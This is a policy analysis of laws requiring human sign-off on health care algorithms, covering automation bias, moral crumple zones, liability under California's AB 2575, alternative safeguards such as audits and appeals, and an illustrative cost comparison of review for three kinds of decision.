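Experiments on automation bias partly support the fear that reviewers will approve whatever the software proposes. Supporters of mandatory sign-off can reply that even a mediocre reviewer catches some mistakes, and that a legislature can make reviewers more likely to catch them by requiring them to open the notes.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green 2021) surveys and criticizes 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Some forbid decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. The health care measures follow the same patterns. Nebraska has a sole-basis rule, California's AB 1979 protects clinicians' ability to use their judgment, and S. 443, a South Carolina bill that never became law, would have required reviewers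 to "meaningfully review" decisions.

Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. They defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. He argues that the policies also cause harm by making it easier to adopt a tool that nobody should use. An agency can tell its critics that a human makes the final decision, and the company that sold the tool can blame that human when something goes wrong.

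This could happen in insurance. Suppose a tool regularly forecasts too few days of care for patients who live alone. Without a sign-off rule, a regulator might ask whether the forecasts are accurate, but with one, the insurer can answer that a physician decides every case, and the regulator may not investigate further. UnitedHealth responded to the nH Predict lawsuit by saying that the tool doesn't make coverage determinations. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone judge the forecasts.

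Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to submit that justification for public review before adopting the tool.

That remedy suits governments better than private insurers, which already use these tools and don't ask the public for permission. A state that repealed its sign-off law while waiting for something better would leave patients with neither protection. Green also objects mainly to untested oversight. If an insurer plants wrong recommendations and its reviewers catch 80 percent of them, it has the kind of evidence Green asks for. The criticism therefore applies to most of the statutes as written, but much less to a sign-off rule that includes testing. No researcher seems to have compared the tools that insurers adopt in states with and without a rule, so it is unclear whether sign-off rules encourage bad tools.

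Review also slows care. In coverage decisions the delay is manageable, because software can approve most requests immediately and a deadline like Nebraska's limits the wait for the rest. In treatment, a review rule can delay every patient. A sepsis alert would lose most of its value if a nurse had to wait for a doctor's signature before responding. Opponents of SB 903, the therapy bill that California's governor vetoed, argued that clinicians would constantly have to review and sign off on AI activity, "even if routine", according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026). Signing off on many trivial items also teaches people to sign without reading. Supporters would do better to ask for fewer signatures and a more thorough review before each one.

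Where the software is more accurate than the reviewer, overrides can add errors, as the pooled experiments found on average. But software can predict accurately and still be a poor guide to care, as the pneumonia model was. A forecast like nH Predict's could closely match earlier patients' stays even if some of those patients went home too soon. The risk of added errors also matters less for coverage, where needlessly overriding a denial mostly wastes money. In treatment, errors in either direction can harm the patient. A doctor who overrides a correct insulin dose can put the patient in the hospital, so a legislature should want good evidence about the reviewers before it requires sign-off on software that usually gets the dose right.

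### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes automated systems in which a human operator gets the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it. Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone," after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash so that the people inside are less likely to be hurt. In these automated systems, the technology is protected instead of the person.

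One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots mostly monitor the automation. The crew had a little over four minutes to recover, and they responded wrongly. American headlines focused on the pilots' errors. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

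Aviation rules encourage blaming the pilot. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so almost anything that happens afterward counts as the pilot's mistake. A sign-off rule can assign responsibility the same way. If the law treats the software's output as only a recommendation, the physician who accepted it is formally responsible for every error, no matter how little they could have done to prevent it.

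In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error". A reviewer who reads an automated summary that omits a patient's weak foot is in a similar position.

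Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Public blame went mainly to the software and its manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had worked on the causes for months before the press reported them.

Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, but the cases suggest that a fair judgment of either depends on what the person could know and do at the time. By that test, the doctor who approves fifty blood pressure doses without reading them deserves the blame if there was time to read them, but much of the blame belongs to the clinic if it left too little time.

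### Who pays when the software is wrong

Suppose one of those fifty patients has kidney disease and the new dose badly hurts them. The patient could sue the doctor for malpractice, the clinic for choosing a poor tool or rushing its staff, and the developer for a defective or carelessly designed product.

The developer and the clinic would both blame the doctor. They could argue comparative fault, meaning the doctor shares the responsibility and the jury should assign each party a percentage of it. Or they could argue that the doctor's failure to reject the dose was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal chain between their own mistakes and the injury. A defendant who wins the second argument owes nothing.

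If a jury in a $1 million case would put 50 percent of the fault on the developer, 30 percent on the clinic and 20 percent on the doctor, the doctor's share would be $200,000. But the doctor alone would owe the full $1 million if the developer and the clinic both escaped liability through superseding cause. Real cases are messier, since malpractice insurance pays most awards, employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence, and California caps some damages.

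In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI already can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the Board of Behavioral Sciences' analysis of AB 2575. That bill, by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, would also have stopped anyone who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" a clinical decision support system from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause of the harm. National Nurses United (2026) welcomed this provision as an end to the scapegoating of health workers.

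The clause was narrower than that suggests. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), defendants could still have argued comparative fault or shown that they took reasonable precautions, such as clear warnings about the system's limits. The ordinary rules would still have governed malpractice suits against individual licensed caregivers, so a careless doctor would have gained no immunity. In the example, the bill would have kept the developer and the clinic in the case without setting how much each should pay.

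The bill would also have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" the worker's decision to override or rely on the software. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except a policy of always accepting the software's output. David Simon of the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that a clinician whose override hurt a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". Ortega replied that nurses must still follow the standard of care. Ortega was right under the final text, which would have let a hospital discipline a nurse for a dangerous override as long as the danger was the reason.

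The Assembly gave the bill final approval by 51 votes to 16 on August 31, 2026, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 30. According to Holland & Knight, his reasons were that the "solely based on" standard was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

The first objection is sound, though it could also have led to a stronger bill. Employers rarely have only one reason for firing someone, and a hospital might have defeated a worker's claim by showing that the worker had been late a few times. Nebraska's sole-basis rule for insurers has the same flaw. As for the second objection, the legislature had tried to keep the commissioner out of medical questions by providing that the office need not decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital says it fired a nurse because the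 override was reckless, someone has to determine whether it was. A medical or nursing board could advise on that.

Neither reason concerns the liability clause. Newsom praised the bill's goals and asked legislators to try again. They could therefore pass the clause by itself in 2027 without reopening the argument over the Labor Commissioner.

Clinicians in California currently have the responsibility without the protection, as Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Under AB 1979 they must remain able to use their own judgment, but no new law protects those who use it to disagree. Newsom did sign a related bill, SB 947, as part of a package described in Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026). From July 2027, SB 947 bars employers from disciplining or firing someone on software output alone. This would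 help a nurse whom a monitoring program had flagged for too many overrides, but not one whose manager dislikes the overrides.

An insurer's reviewer who signs a bad denial has little to fear personally, and the lawsuits over PxDx and nH Predict name the companies. The companies' risk is also limited, because under ERISA a worker who proves that a plan wrongly refused care can generally recover the benefit and perhaps attorney's fees, but not compensation for the injury that followed. If a refused scan leads to permanent nerve damage, the plan may owe only the price of the scan. Sign-off rules can't make up for this weak deterrent, and a state can't change ERISA's remedies for the plans it doesn't regulate.

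### Other ways to catch mistakes

A random audit costs far less than sign-off, about $32,000 compared with $2 million in the earlier examples. But it happens after the decision, so it mostly helps later patients. It suits mistakes that can still be corrected, and it is the only practical way to find out whether sign-off works.

Another option is to let the software deny care provisionally and send the case to a person as soon as the patient or doctor objects. If 30 percent objected, the insurer would pay for 24,000 reviews, or $600,000. But the people who most need help may not object. At Medicare Advantage's 2024 rates, appeals would reverse about five of every 50 wrongful denials, or somewhat more if patients with good cases appeal more often. Green also doubts human appeals after the fact, since the person hearing the appeal may defer to the software too. A prompt appeal works better when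 the patient has to do very little, for example when the doctor's office can object with one click and coverage continues until a clinician answers.

Testing a tool before use catches mistakes it would otherwise repeat on every patient. Hospitals seem to test less than they should. Health Access California, a consumer group cited by the California Assembly, says that only 9 percent of health facilities have tested their AI models for bias under real conditions. From January 2027, California's SB 503 will require developers to give hospitals documentation on a system's training data, performance, bias testing and foreseeable risks. The law sets no minimum accuracy, so a hospital could install a tool even if the documentation shows that it performs badly.

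The April version of AB 2575 would have required hospitals to explain each system's inputs, limits and known biases to the clinicians using it, at least 90 days before first use. The University of California estimated that this would cost it about $30 million a year, mostly for getting details from vendors. Legislators reduced the requirement to an inventory and a summary on request, then dropped it (CalMatters, 2026). Thirty million dollars a year is a lot to spend on notices that busy people may not read. A one-page list of the situations in which a tool tends to fail would cost less and might help reviewers more, because they need to know when to be suspicious.

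An insurer could also set limits in advance, as UpDoc's dosing software does for treatment. For example, it could let software extend a rehabilitation stay any number of times but never shorten one below what the treating doctor ordered. Such limits work best for preventing large errors of a known kind.

The Cicero Institute's model, the basis of the failed Idaho and Iowa bills, would license the software itself. The nurses' union might like that this leaves the company no clinician to blame. A company that sold a licensed autonomous system in California couldn't blame the AI either, so it would have to defend its own testing and product. But the state's board would have to judge the evidence for each system, and probably again after each major update, and few states have the expertise to do that. A license also doesn't help patients who are harmed before the board notices a pattern. Licensing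 makes most sense for narrow tasks where someone can count the errors, like the eye test for diabetes.

### Three decisions compared

Green sorts decisions by how much human discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A legislator also has to ask how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the patient could object in time.

The table applies these questions to three decisions, using invented numbers for 1,000 decisions of each kind. A physician costs $150 an hour and spends 32 minutes on a rehabilitation denial, three on a prescription renewal and ten on a scan. Reviewers catch half of the software's mistakes but wrongly reverse 2 percent of its correct decisions. Each wrong reversal wastes a $7,000 rehabilitation stay, interrupts a drug (which costs $100 for the blood pressure pill and $500 for the blood thinner), or refuses a scan worth $4,000 more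 to the patient than it costs. Prescriptions have two columns because the results depend so much on the drug.

| | Denying a rehabilitation stay | Renewing a blood pressure pill | Renewing a blood thinner | Approving a back scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software's mistakes | 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Harm from each mistake | $20,000, net of the cost of care | $2,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Can anyone undo it? | Often not, since lost strength may not return | Usually, by changing the drug | Not after a serious bleed | No, but it mostly costs money |
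| Who could object? | A sick patient, within days | A patient who notices side effects | The patient, often too late | The insurer |
| Gain from the mistakes reviewers catch | $500,000 | $1,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Cost of the reviews | $80,000 | $7,500 | $7,500 | $25,000 |
| Loss from wrong reversals | $133,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $76,000 |
| Net result of mandatory sign-off | $287,000 gain | $8,500 loss | $32,500 gain | $76,000 loss |

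The case for mandatory sign-off is strongest for the rehabilitation denial. The decision needs discretion, because whether a patient can manage at home depends on stairs, relatives and confidence as much as on the diagnosis. Winning an appeal months later doesn't restore the strength the patient lost. With these numbers, sign-off is worth requiring if reviewers catch more than about 21 percent of the mistakes. A reviewer who reads the file and calls the facility can reach that rate, but one who signs in batches can't. The insurer should keep paying for the stay until the review is finished, or the patient may have to go home before anyone has read the notes.

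For the blood pressure pill, requiring a physician to sign each renewal would be worthwhile only if the software were wrong at least about once in a hundred renewals, ten times as often as assumed. Checking a monthly sample and relying on a few fixed limits, such as no renewal when a blood test is overdue, would be a better use of the physician's time. For the blood thinner, sign-off is worthwhile even though the software is wrong only once in a thousand renewals, because a mistake can be fatal. Patients are unlikely to object to either renewal, because they asked for the drug and probably don't know that it interacts with a new one. A statute that set a single rule for all prescription renewals would be wrong for one of these two drugs.

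Sign-off on scan approvals does harm. The reviewers save $25,000 on unnecessary scans, which only covers their pay, while 19 patients lose scans they needed. Even if the reviewers never wrongly refused a scan, they would only break even, and all 1,000 patients would have to wait for the review. An insurer that suspects it is paying for too many back scans can reread a sample of its approvals at any time.
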